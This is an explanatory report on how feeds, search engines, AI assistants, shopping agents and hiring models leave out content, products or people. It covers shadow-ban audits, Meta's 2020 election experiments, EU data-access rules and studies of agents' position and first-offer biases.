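Suspecting demotion can change people's behaviour even where demotion is rare. Bucher (2012), in *Want to be on the top?*, argues that Facebook reversed the logic of the Panopticon, an imagined prison whose inmates behave well because a guard might be watching at any moment. Facebook's users risked not being seen, and the way to be seen was to keep posting, liking and commenting.

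Bucher tracked her own Facebook profile for two months in 2011. On one April day, friends and pages had produced 280 stories, and the default feed showed 45. Some of the 45 were summaries that Facebook had generated, such as a notice that one friend had commented on another's photo, so Bucher put a story's real chance of appearing at about 12%. In another sample of 42 stories, only three were posts by friends with no likes or comments. One person's feed from 2011 is weak evidence about today's systems, but it shows how a user could conclude that only popular posts get seen.

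People can easily be wrong when they conclude that a platform has suppressed them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which 44% of the people who believed they had been shadow-banned had inferred it from a fall in engagement, which has many other possible causes. Earlier tests of about 25,000 US Twitter accounts found that shadow bans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. Ibrahim and Girmay followed 67 political accounts on TikTok in April 2026 and found no evidence that the platform moderately or severely suppressed either side on Donald Trump or Israel and Palestine, though their method could have missed a small effect or the demotion of single posts. Creators who believe they are being suppressed still change what they post, so secret demotion also affects people the platform has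 never demoted.

### How much is lost

Marketing firms estimate that an American sees 4,000 to 10,000 ads a day, so missing one is trivial for most people. It matters more when the ad is for something valuable and a whole group is less likely to see it. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that lowering men's share of impressions from 55% to about 52% in the small-business campaign would have shown the ads to over 4,000 more women in 31 weeks.

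People can also hear about opportunities elsewhere, and lack of awareness may not be what stops them from applying. *Closing the SNAP Gap* (2025) attributes low enrolment in poor areas mainly to difficulties with travel and paperwork, and less to lack of awareness. *Mind the Gap* (2023) likewise finds limits to what text reminders can achieve while those barriers remain. Showing more ads to Spanish speakers might therefore raise their enrolment by less than the gap in applications suggests. But GetCalFresh's ad leads to a simpler online form, so a person who misses the ad also misses help with these barriers.

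Evidence about final outcomes is much weaker. The food-benefit study comes closest because it counted submitted applications, but it did not track who received benefits. The job-ad audits counted who saw an ad, and sometimes who clicked, but not who was hired. Women own 39% of US businesses, and the agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke feared that a skewed campaign would widen the gap. The clicks recorded in that study can't show how many fewer businesses women started as a result. These studies establish unequal access to information, but any resulting loss of jobs or income remains an inference.

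### Losses that feed on themselves

Small losses can grow if the system learns from its own choices. In Singh and Joachims's model, the chance of a click is exposure multiplied by relevance. If 1,000 employers see the list of engineers, about 820 will click on the first candidate (1.00 × 0.82) and 274 on the sixth (0.36 × 0.77). Software that treated clicks as a direct measure of relevance would estimate that the first candidate suits 82% of employers and the sixth only 27%, a gap of 55 percentage points when the true gap is 5. The next ranking would then be even less likely to move the sixth candidate up. Engineers have methods to correct for position, but a company has to choose to use them.

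Bucher described a similar loop on Facebook. People can only like posts they see, and liking a friend's post made that friend's later posts more likely to appear. In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithm changed whom people followed, which is direct evidence that the effects of ranking can persist in a similar way.

But losses don't always build up. Grüning and Katsaros followed some Nextdoor members for 200 days after hiding offensive posts from them and found no change in behaviour. In Biega and colleagues' simulations, unfairness kept growing under a fixed order and stayed low when people took turns. The cumulative loss for any one post may be impossible to calculate. As Gillespie notes, how far a post spreads tomorrow depends on who happens to see it today, so there is no normal reach to compare it with.

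## Detecting what a feed or search engine leaves out

Researchers can measure an omission only against a baseline, an account of what the system could have shown instead. If a post has no normal reach, for example, nobody can show that its reach was too low without choosing something to compare it with.

Sometimes it is obvious what a ranking should be compared with. In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a reservation system that came to list many airlines' flights. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues recount in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) that the company's staff learned users tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and chose ranking criteria that favoured American's own flights. Travel agents and competitors noticed because the first flight was often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. They could look up the other flights and use price and duration to judge which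 ones should have ranked higher. In 1984 US regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Social media feeds have no equivalent list of available posts to check them against, and there is no agreed measure of which posts should appear.

### Choosing a baseline

In the invented example below, Ana's feed shows her 20 posts, and 4 of them (20%) are news. A researcher wants to know whether the feed suppresses news.

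| Baseline | News in the baseline | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible items: all 1,000 posts the system could have chosen for Ana | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | News gets twice its share |
| Chronological feed: the newest 20 posts from accounts Ana follows | 8 of 20 (40%) | Ranking halves the news |
| Random holdout: users for whom the platform has switched off a rule that demotes links | 5 of 20 on average (25%) | The rule removes a fifth of the news, if users under it average 4 like Ana |
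| Another person's results: Ben's feed | 2 of 20 (10%) | Ana gets twice as much news as Ben |

These findings are all correct, but a newspaper that wants to accuse the platform of burying news will cite the comparison with the chronological feed, and the platform will cite the comparison with the eligible items.

The list of eligible items comes closest to a record of what the system left out, but usually only the platform has it. The list also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary. X gathers about 1,700 candidates from a far larger stock of posts, so a post that never became a candidate counts as left out only if the researcher compares the feed with the whole stock. Most eligible posts would also bore Ana, so a feed that matched the list perfectly could be useless to her.

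Outsiders can often rebuild a chronological feed from public posts, which is why so many studies use one. But the 40% figure may be due more to how often news outlets post than to the ranking.

A random holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from whom the platform withholds a feature. Because the choice is random, a difference between this group's average and that of other users is good evidence that the feature caused it. But the comparison covers only that feature. If the rest of the system also ranks news low, it does so for both groups, and the comparison won't show it. Ranking can also change whom people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X, so the groups may become less alike during a long holdout.

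Another person's results are the easiest baseline to get. Comparing against them can show that a system treats two people differently, but not which of them gets the normal treatment or what the system hides from both. Paired-ad audits have the same limits.

### Auditing from outside

Social scientists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them equivalent résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha. Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing online platforms in a similar way and described five designs, which differ in how much the researcher controls.

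One way to detect omissions is to read the code. This can establish that a rule exists, such as X's 48-hour limit on posts, but it rarely shows how often the rule leaves out a particular group. Sandvig and colleagues point out that the code is unlikely to contain an explicit instruction to discriminate by race, because the effect comes from the code and the data together. By 2014, the discussion site Reddit had published most of its ranking code, except for a small piece it kept secret to stop spammers from exploiting it. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of the published code did. Sandvig and colleagues discuss a proposal to deposit such code with trusted experts, but they doubt that reading it would be enough.

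A scraping audit uses a script to send a platform many requests and record the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this with Netflix's web pages and counted 76,897 categories of film. Scraping works well for public material such as search results, but a script that sends thousands of requests doesn't resemble any real user, so it may miss what the system does to personalized results. Scraping also records patterns without explaining them. Researchers in the US also worried about prosecution under a computer crime law, and one of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that such scraping was almost certainly illegal.

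A few searches by hand can reveal a ranking rule if the rule is crude. Sandvig and colleagues cite work from 2010 by the researcher Benjamin Edelman, who found that Google Health always came first in his searches for health terms. Google had said that it didn't hard-code results this way. Competing health sites lost traffic, but users had little reason to complain, since the page they got may have been as good as the ones below it.

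Automated test accounts, or sock puppets, give researchers more control. Two accounts can be identical except that one claims to be 20 years old and the other 60, or one watches videos about poverty and the other doesn't. If their feeds differ consistently, that difference between the accounts is the likely cause. Sock puppets also suit subjects that volunteers may not want to discuss, such as HIV status. But they give the platform false data, and it may object or shut them down. Researchers also can't infer much from an invented 60-year-old about how many real 60-year-olds get the same treatment, because real people have longer and messier histories.

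Real users can instead donate records of what they saw, such as screenshots, saved pages or data from browser extensions. This avoids relying on memory. Sandvig and colleagues note that in some surveys, people's accounts of their own behaviour have been wrong as much as half the time. Volunteers may still differ from other users, and it can be unclear why their results differ. If poorer users get worse search results, the engine may be treating them differently or they may be searching for different things. A donated feed also contains only what the platform showed, so researchers have to get a baseline for comparison elsewhere, as Milli and colleagues did with their chronological tweets.

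Sandvig and colleagues thought the most promising design was to pay many people to carry out set tasks, such as running the same search from different countries and sending in the results. This gives researchers much of the control that sock puppets offer without using fake accounts, and they thought it less likely to break the law. Paying people can be expensive, although volunteers might do the tasks for free.

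Since then, researchers have also used browser extensions to change feeds instead of just recording them. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down people's X feeds this way, without X's help. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain wrote that altering users' feeds had seemed an insurmountable challenge before this method. Because the extension assigns people to different rankings at random, researchers can measure how seeing less of something affects them. However, the extension can reorder only posts that the platform has sent to the browser or that the researchers have collected elsewhere. It can't access the posts the platform considered and rejected, and it doesn't work in a phone app.

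### Looking for shadow bans on Twitter

Shadow banning is easier to test for when search results omit an account completely. An account should appear when someone searches for its exact name, so a tester who finds it missing needs no further baseline. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) used this kind of check on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. Twitter had denied shadow banning in 2018 and attributed some known problems to bugs.

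Their software looked for three restrictions:

- **Suggestion ban.** Twitter never suggests the account when another user starts typing its name.
- **Search ban.** The account doesn't appear in search results, even for its exact name.
- **Ghost ban.** Other users see a notice that the tweet is unavailable in place of the account's tweets.

Le Merrer and colleagues could not test every account, so they started from four sets: random accounts, accounts that a tracking website had listed as bots, celebrities, and members of the French parliament. They followed replies and retweets from each starting account to other users, then did the same from those users. The table therefore covers these accounts and the networks around them.

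| Starting accounts | Profiles in their networks | Profiles with a ban | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 424,489 | 9,967 | 2.3% |
| Listed as bots | 1,179,949 | 23,358 | 2.0% |
| Celebrities | 908,131 | 6,805 | 0.7% |
| French members of parliament | 348,640 | 1,746 | 0.5% |

Bans were almost five times as common around random accounts as around French politicians. They were slightly less common around listed bots than around random accounts. This is surprising if Twitter was mainly restricting bots, although the figures don't show how often the listed bots themselves were banned.

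Le Merrer and colleagues then compared two explanations for the bans, using only the networks around random accounts. In the first, bans came from a bug that affected every account with the same 2.34% probability. The second used a model from epidemiology, in which about 1.5% of accounts started with a ban and each passed it to each of its contacts with a probability of about 9.6%. The researchers chose this model as a simple way to produce clusters, and didn't mean that bans are literally contagious.

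The bans were heavily clustered. In one network of 703 accounts, about 319 (45.4%) had a ban. A bug that struck at random would have hit about 16, and the chance of it hitting 319 is less than 1 in 10^300. Among the contacts of accounts with a ban, 9.3% also had one, about four times the overall rate. The clustering model predicted the number of bans well for 2.68 times as many networks as the random model did, while the random model gave a very low probability to the observed number for 5.35 times as many networks as the clustering model did.

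This rules out a bug that is equally likely to affect any account, but a real bug might affect accounts that use the same language or app, and people who share these often talk to each other. A deliberate rule against spam would also produce clusters, because spammers retweet one another. Le Merrer and colleagues show that the bans followed some pattern, but not that Twitter intended it or that the accounts had done nothing to deserve it. They didn't examine what the accounts had posted.

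Two other results make a policy somewhat more likely than a fault. First, the bans were nested. The researchers found 41,071 suggestion bans, 23,219 search bans and 3,681 ghost bans, and nearly every account with a ghost ban also had the two milder bans. A system of escalating penalties would produce this pattern, though a single snapshot can't show that the penalties came in that order. Second, a model given only public profile data, such as how many tweets and pictures an account had posted, could tell accounts with a ban from those without one 80.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

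The random starting accounts all dated from before late 2015, because Twitter's newer account numbers were too sparse to sample, and the researchers dropped users who had posted nothing since 2019. Their tests should produce no false alarms about reduced visibility, since each one records an account or tweet that is actually missing. But they can't detect a tweet that Twitter has moved from fifth place in a timeline to fiftieth. A tweet has no correct position in a timeline, so a researcher looking for that kind of demotion again has to choose a baseline.

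### The 2020 election experiments

A platform can avoid many of these difficulties by running the experiment itself. During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on a set of studies in which it changed what consenting users saw. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users whose feeds showed the newest posts first with a control group that kept the usual algorithm. It sampled about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works.

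People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on polarization and concluded that feed algorithms might not be its root cause.

Content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of Facebook's algorithmic feed than of its chronological feed, which suggested that the algorithm was protecting people from misinformation. Equivalently, the chronological feed's share was about 69% higher than the algorithmic feed's.

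Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group spent part of the experiment on an emergency version of Facebook's algorithm, and that Guess and colleagues didn't report this in their paper. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election on 3 November, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible.

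To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that recorded how often Facebook users saw links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of views fell by about 24% from election day and stayed lower until early March 2021, a period that includes roughly the last 50 of the experiment's 90 days. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the 40.9% gap.

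The changes probably don't account for the whole gap. If they lowered the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% for the whole experiment, the share without them would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78 of the chronological feed's, which is still 22% lower. Since the changes covered only part of the period, the remaining gap might be nearer to 30%. These estimates are rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. One used outside ratings of news outlets' accuracy, and the other counted any post by a user with two or more reports. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation before the vote could have exaggerated the 24% drop.

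Guess and colleagues replied that their results stood. They had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and their paper had said that a different ranking system might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that they agreed readers shouldn't apply the findings to other periods. Their reply answers the charge that the experiment was invalid, but it answers the complaint about disclosure less well, because readers couldn't learn from a general warning about other algorithms that this one had changed midway through the experiment.

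It is unclear how much the academics knew. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of the co-authors, but according to Courthouse News it had no right to approve the paper before publication.

The finding about attitudes looks more reliable than the finding about misinformation. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment from the election, which cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and had no measurable effect on many outcomes. A temporary 24% cut in the control group is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect of misinformation on opinion. The average user saw little of this content to begin with. But the emergency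 changes may have altered other parts of the feed, and most of their details remain unknown.

The argument has since widened to whether academics should run such studies with platforms at all. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* contends that relying on a company's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, two of the project's academics, had already rejected the claim that they gave Meta control over how they coded their variables. But in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025) they agree that companies have too much power over access to data. Bagchi and colleagues could make their criticism only because Meta had shared the dataset of links, and by 2024 Meta hadn't updated it for two years.

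### Access to platform data in Europe

The European Union has tried to reduce this dependence on the companies' goodwill. Its Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with stricter rules for those that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission enforces the stricter rules and decides which services they cover. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that it added ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox in August 2026. Article 40 requires services under the stricter rules to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections.

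The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request platform data. Under Article 40(12), in force since 2023, they apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, including the history of what platforms recommended to each user, and national regulators vet the applicants. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, researchers using Article 40(12) in its first year met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

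In December 2025, X became the first company to be fined for failing to give researchers access to data. The European Commission fined it €120 million, €40 million of it for this failure. X had interpreted the eligibility rules too strictly, reviewed applications slowly, limited how much data researchers could take, and banned scraping in its terms of service. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision established that a platform can't use prices to restrict research, turn researchers away because of their affiliation or location, or forbid scraping by contract.

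X then promised free access, faster reviews and new terms that don't prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, after which there will be an external audit. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that a board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of its auditing measures. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the legal challenge to the fine.

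Researchers who get access to a platform's data may still get incomplete data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of the tools that Meta and TikTok provide for researchers. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, the auditors used sock puppet accounts to record every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent them. They then requested the same posts through the official tools. The recordings gave them a full list of what the tools should have returned, which most studies of omission lack.

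Instagram's official tool excluded 49.35% of the posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts, and some of the posts that became unavailable had already received millions of views. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that the website sends to a user's browser. The fields missing from the official tools included moderation labels and markers that a post had been downranked. A researcher who used these tools to look for demotion would therefore miss many of the posts most likely to have been demoted, as well as the labels that identify them.

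Bekavac and Palmieri therefore give the most weight to X's promise on scraping, since only independently collected data can expose such gaps. But X has promised only to stop forbidding scraping by contract, and the promise doesn't cover technical blocking.

Even a complete record of what users saw would leave out the posts a system considered and rejected. The second route covers internal data, so it might reach those posts. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported that it opened on 29 October 2025. According to European Commission guidance (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks and publish their results free of charge, so an author who suspects a platform has demoted her can't apply on her own behalf. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that by 19 May 2026 regulators had received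 49 applications and were still assessing them.

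## What AI assistants and shopping agents select and omit

A homeowner searching the web for a carpenter can keep opening pages of results and reach the carpenter listed on the fifth. An AI assistant asked the same question gives a short answer that names perhaps three carpenters, with no second page. The homeowner can ask for more names, but the assistant may run a new search instead of continuing down the old list.

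### From a question to one answer

An assistant that searches the web usually rewrites the question as one or more search queries, retrieves a list of pages, chooses some to read, and writes a summary that names a few of those pages. The details vary between products.

Suppose a homeowner tells an assistant that one tread of an oak staircase is loose and asks who can fix it. The assistant searches for "stair repair" and the name of the town. The search may miss a joiner whose website offers "restoration of period woodwork". It returns 20 pages. Four are on sites that block the assistant's software, and the assistant reads only the first eight of the other 16 because reading takes time and computing power. It then names three businesses whose pages gave a clear price or rating. A results page for the same query would have shown all 20 links and let the homeowner open any of them.

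The joiner's loss is the hardest to notice. In an ordinary search, the homeowner chooses the search terms and can try others if the results look poor. When the assistant chooses the terms, the homeowner may not know what they were. In the final step, the assistant can also use a fact from a page without naming the page, an omission that isn't possible in a list of links. The publisher then gets neither credit nor a visitor.

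### News sources that go missing

Commercial chatbots differ widely in how often they cite the BBC. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tracked their citations over 14 days. Grok 4 attributed its answers to BBC articles 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 did so 0.2% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did.

Permission probably explains this better than the quality of the BBC's journalism or of the chatbots' searches. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers it wants to keep out. Compliance is voluntary, but the BBC has actively enforced its restrictions and has threatened legal action against AI firms that take its articles without authorization. A company that respects the file will cite the BBC less, so Grok's high figure may only mean that its crawler complies less often. The other chatbots mostly relied on secondary sources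 when they answered correctly.

The BBC chose to keep crawlers out, but readers who ask a chatbot about the news had no say in that decision and may not realize that a major source is missing. If reliable outlets block crawlers more often than unreliable ones, the remaining sources will be less reliable on average. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that a ratings organization had assessed. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

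These figures overstate the likely effect on live answers. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training material and another, ChatGPT-User, to fetch pages in response to users' requests, and fewer outlets blocked ChatGPT-User. But publishers can't always tell which purpose a crawler serves. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists a crawler name associated with Anthropic that appears in server logs but has no documentation. A publisher that wants its articles cited by assistants but not used for training has to guess what such a crawler does.

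Some sites also block crawlers outright instead of just asking them to stay away through robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tested for this by requesting pages under the names of AI crawlers. It found that 24.8% of reputable news sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block requests under the name ClaudeBot. The two studies used different samples and looked at different companies' crawlers, but together they suggest that a crawler that obeys robots.txt loses access to a much larger share of reputable sites than of misinformation sites, while one that ignores it is blocked by both at about the same rate.

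An assistant that answers without searching depends on its training data, where reliable news is also becoming scarcer. The study of 3,668 outlets examined FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training language models, and found that the share from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% in the 2020 material to 0.26% in the 2025 material. Neither crawler study measured whether answers became less accurate as a result.

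### What shopping agents buy

Unlike an assistant that recommends three carpenters, a shopping agent picks one product and can buy it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied these choices in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a picture of the page and asked each model to buy whatever would suit a typical person.

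The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product. They shuffled the products' positions at random and varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. If an agent chose products in one position more often across the versions, the position must have been the reason.

To measure the effects, they fitted a standard model of choice in which every product has a score and

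chance of being chosen = e^(product's score) / sum of e^(score) over all eight products

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score. Since e^1.224 is about 3.4, the model was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical product directly below it. The table applies the researchers' estimates to a page of eight identical products. An agent that ignored position would choose each of them 12.5% of the time.

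| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, first | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, second | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, third | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

People also favour items near the top of a page, but these agents differed in which positions they favoured. The top left corner was by far the best position with GPT-4.1 but below average with Claude Sonnet 4. A shop therefore can't correct for the bias by rearranging its page once, and a seller can't tell how visible its product is to an agent by looking at a human shopper's screen.

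With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise it by about 17%.

Labels mattered too. The next table takes a product that an agent would choose 10% of the time and makes one change.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
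| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three agents were less likely to choose products labelled as ads. An ad can still help a product by buying it a place in the top row, which with Claude Sonnet 4 raised its chances far more than the label lowered them. The "Overall Pick" label gives the shop more power over what agents choose. The researchers assigned it at random, so it carried no information about quality, yet it more than quadrupled the chance that Gemini would choose a product.

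In a separate test that changed only the products' positions, the agents never chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time. Human shoppers' tastes vary, so a product that most people dislike may still find some buyers. If millions of people give the same agent the same vague request, that variety disappears, and a product can lose nearly all its sales because of one model's preferences.

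Users can also lose when an agent picks the wrong product. The researchers ran tests in which the eight products were the same except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly better rating, so there was one correct choice. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest product about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time and the older GPT-4o missed it 71.7% of the time. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes, and newer models generally did better.

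Instructing the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. Replacing the picture of the page with a plain text list barely helped either, so the bias doesn't come from how the agents process images. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some of the position bias remained.

Newer models have since replaced all three, and they may have different biases. In the study, when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top, and sales moved between products although the shop had changed nothing. The percentages in the tables are therefore best read as evidence that such biases can be large and can change without notice.

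Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of the cases. In the rest, the gains were sometimes very large, and one phone cover's share of purchases rose by 23.6 percentage points with Gemini. Because the agent bought exactly one product each time, the other seven sellers together lost as many sales as the first gained, though their products were no worse than before.

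The mock shop had only eight products, no detail pages and no human comparison group, so the test can't show whether agents choose worse than people do. The test also starts after the shop has chosen which eight products to display. In a real shop with thousands of products, most omissions happen at that earlier stage.

### The first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers, covers more of the process. Each customer had an agent that searched for businesses, asked them questions and paid for an order. Each business had its own agent, which answered questions and made offers. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which sold either Mexican food or building work.

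An order satisfied a customer only if it included everything requested, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. The benefit to the customer was

benefit = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose that a dish costs $11 on average. A restaurant with outdoor seating that charges $10 for it gives the customer a benefit of $22 − $10 = $12. One that has no outdoor seating and charges the same gives −$10, because the customer has paid for something unsuitable.

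When the researchers handed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Every model did worse when it had to search for itself, and performance fell as the models saw more results. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was tested with very little reasoning allowed, so it may be able to do better.

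Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, so a business could be found and still lose the sale without being asked anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better purchases.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. They suspect this explains why longer lists did harm. An agent that contacts more businesses contacts more unsuitable ones, and if an unsuitable one answers first, it often gets the order. The agent may never consider an offer from a better restaurant whose software takes a few seconds longer to reply. The exposure formula for ranked lists assumes that attention falls off gradually with position, so it would badly understate the loss to the business that replies second.

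The researchers used simple agents, and they think longer lists may do harm partly because of the models' limits and partly because of how they designed the agents. A developer could reduce the bias with an ordinary rule, such as making the agent wait a minute and compare all the offers it has received.

### Ranking job candidates

Employers use language models to sort job applications, and a small bias can decide whether a recruiter reads a person's résumé. If 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 that a model ranks highest, the model has in practice rejected the other 480. They at least know that they applied, unlike the woman who never saw the sawmill ad.

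Early audits found familiar biases. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a test by Wilson and Caliskan in which AI models preferred résumés with white-associated names over those with Black-associated names 85% of the time. But it also cites a large experiment by An and colleagues in which several leading models scored women higher and Black men lower.

Newer language models show different hiring biases from older ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models released over three years. It adapted the résumé test that social scientists have long used on employers, and ran 24,024 paired job postings through each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the oldest, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later with complete data on gender either favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, or showed no gap. The direction of racial bias also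 reversed between generations. Models that favoured white-sounding names tended to favour male ones too.

Developers may have overcorrected for the earlier bias, though the reversal alone doesn't establish this. An employer who relies on an audit of last year's model may be wrong about which gender the current model favours. The new gap of 5.80 points in favour of women is also three times as large as the earlier gap in favour of men.

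A small gap matters more if many employers use the same model. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that when models share biases, some groups face higher rates of systemic exclusion, in which every employer rejects the same person. In a hypothetical example, five employers each screen out 50% of men and 55% of women. If their choices are independent, all five reject about 3% of men (0.5⁵) and 5% of women (0.55⁵). If they all use one model that always gives the same result, all five reject the same 50% of men and 55% of women, and a woman rejected by one gains nothing by applying to the others. Real employers fall between these extremes because they fill different jobs and give their models different instructions.

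### Advertising inside assistants

Until recently, AI assistants' answers had no paid placements. Google began showing ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025. OpenAI started rolling out ads to ChatGPT's free tier and cheapest paid tier in early 2026. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

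OpenAI's account of how it selects ads changed quickly. In February, *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quoted a statement that OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. If several advertisers matched, OpenAI would show the most relevant one first. In May, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (OpenAI, 2026) announced bidding by the click. By October, an auction set the placement and the price.

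EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's ads are currently chosen. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and uses them to find possible ads. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. Other checks cover each ad's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, the advertiser's targeting and budget, and compliance with OpenAI's policies. An auction then picks from the remaining ads, and a last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

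These stages are much the same as on Facebook, where predicted engagement, budgets and auctions skewed the job ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists looking for a job among the reasons people come to ChatGPT. That makes ChatGPT's ads worth testing for skew, although the similarity alone doesn't prove they are skewed. One difference is that a conversation reveals what someone wants at that moment, so the system could rely less on how similar people behaved. But it can also reveal a person's sex, age or origin even if they never state them.

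In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, outside researchers Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) analyzed on a large scale who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. OpenAI is developing outside checks with two verification companies, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), but those assess whether a conversation is a suitable setting for a brand. They protect the advertiser and wouldn't reveal whether some group of users had missed an opportunity.

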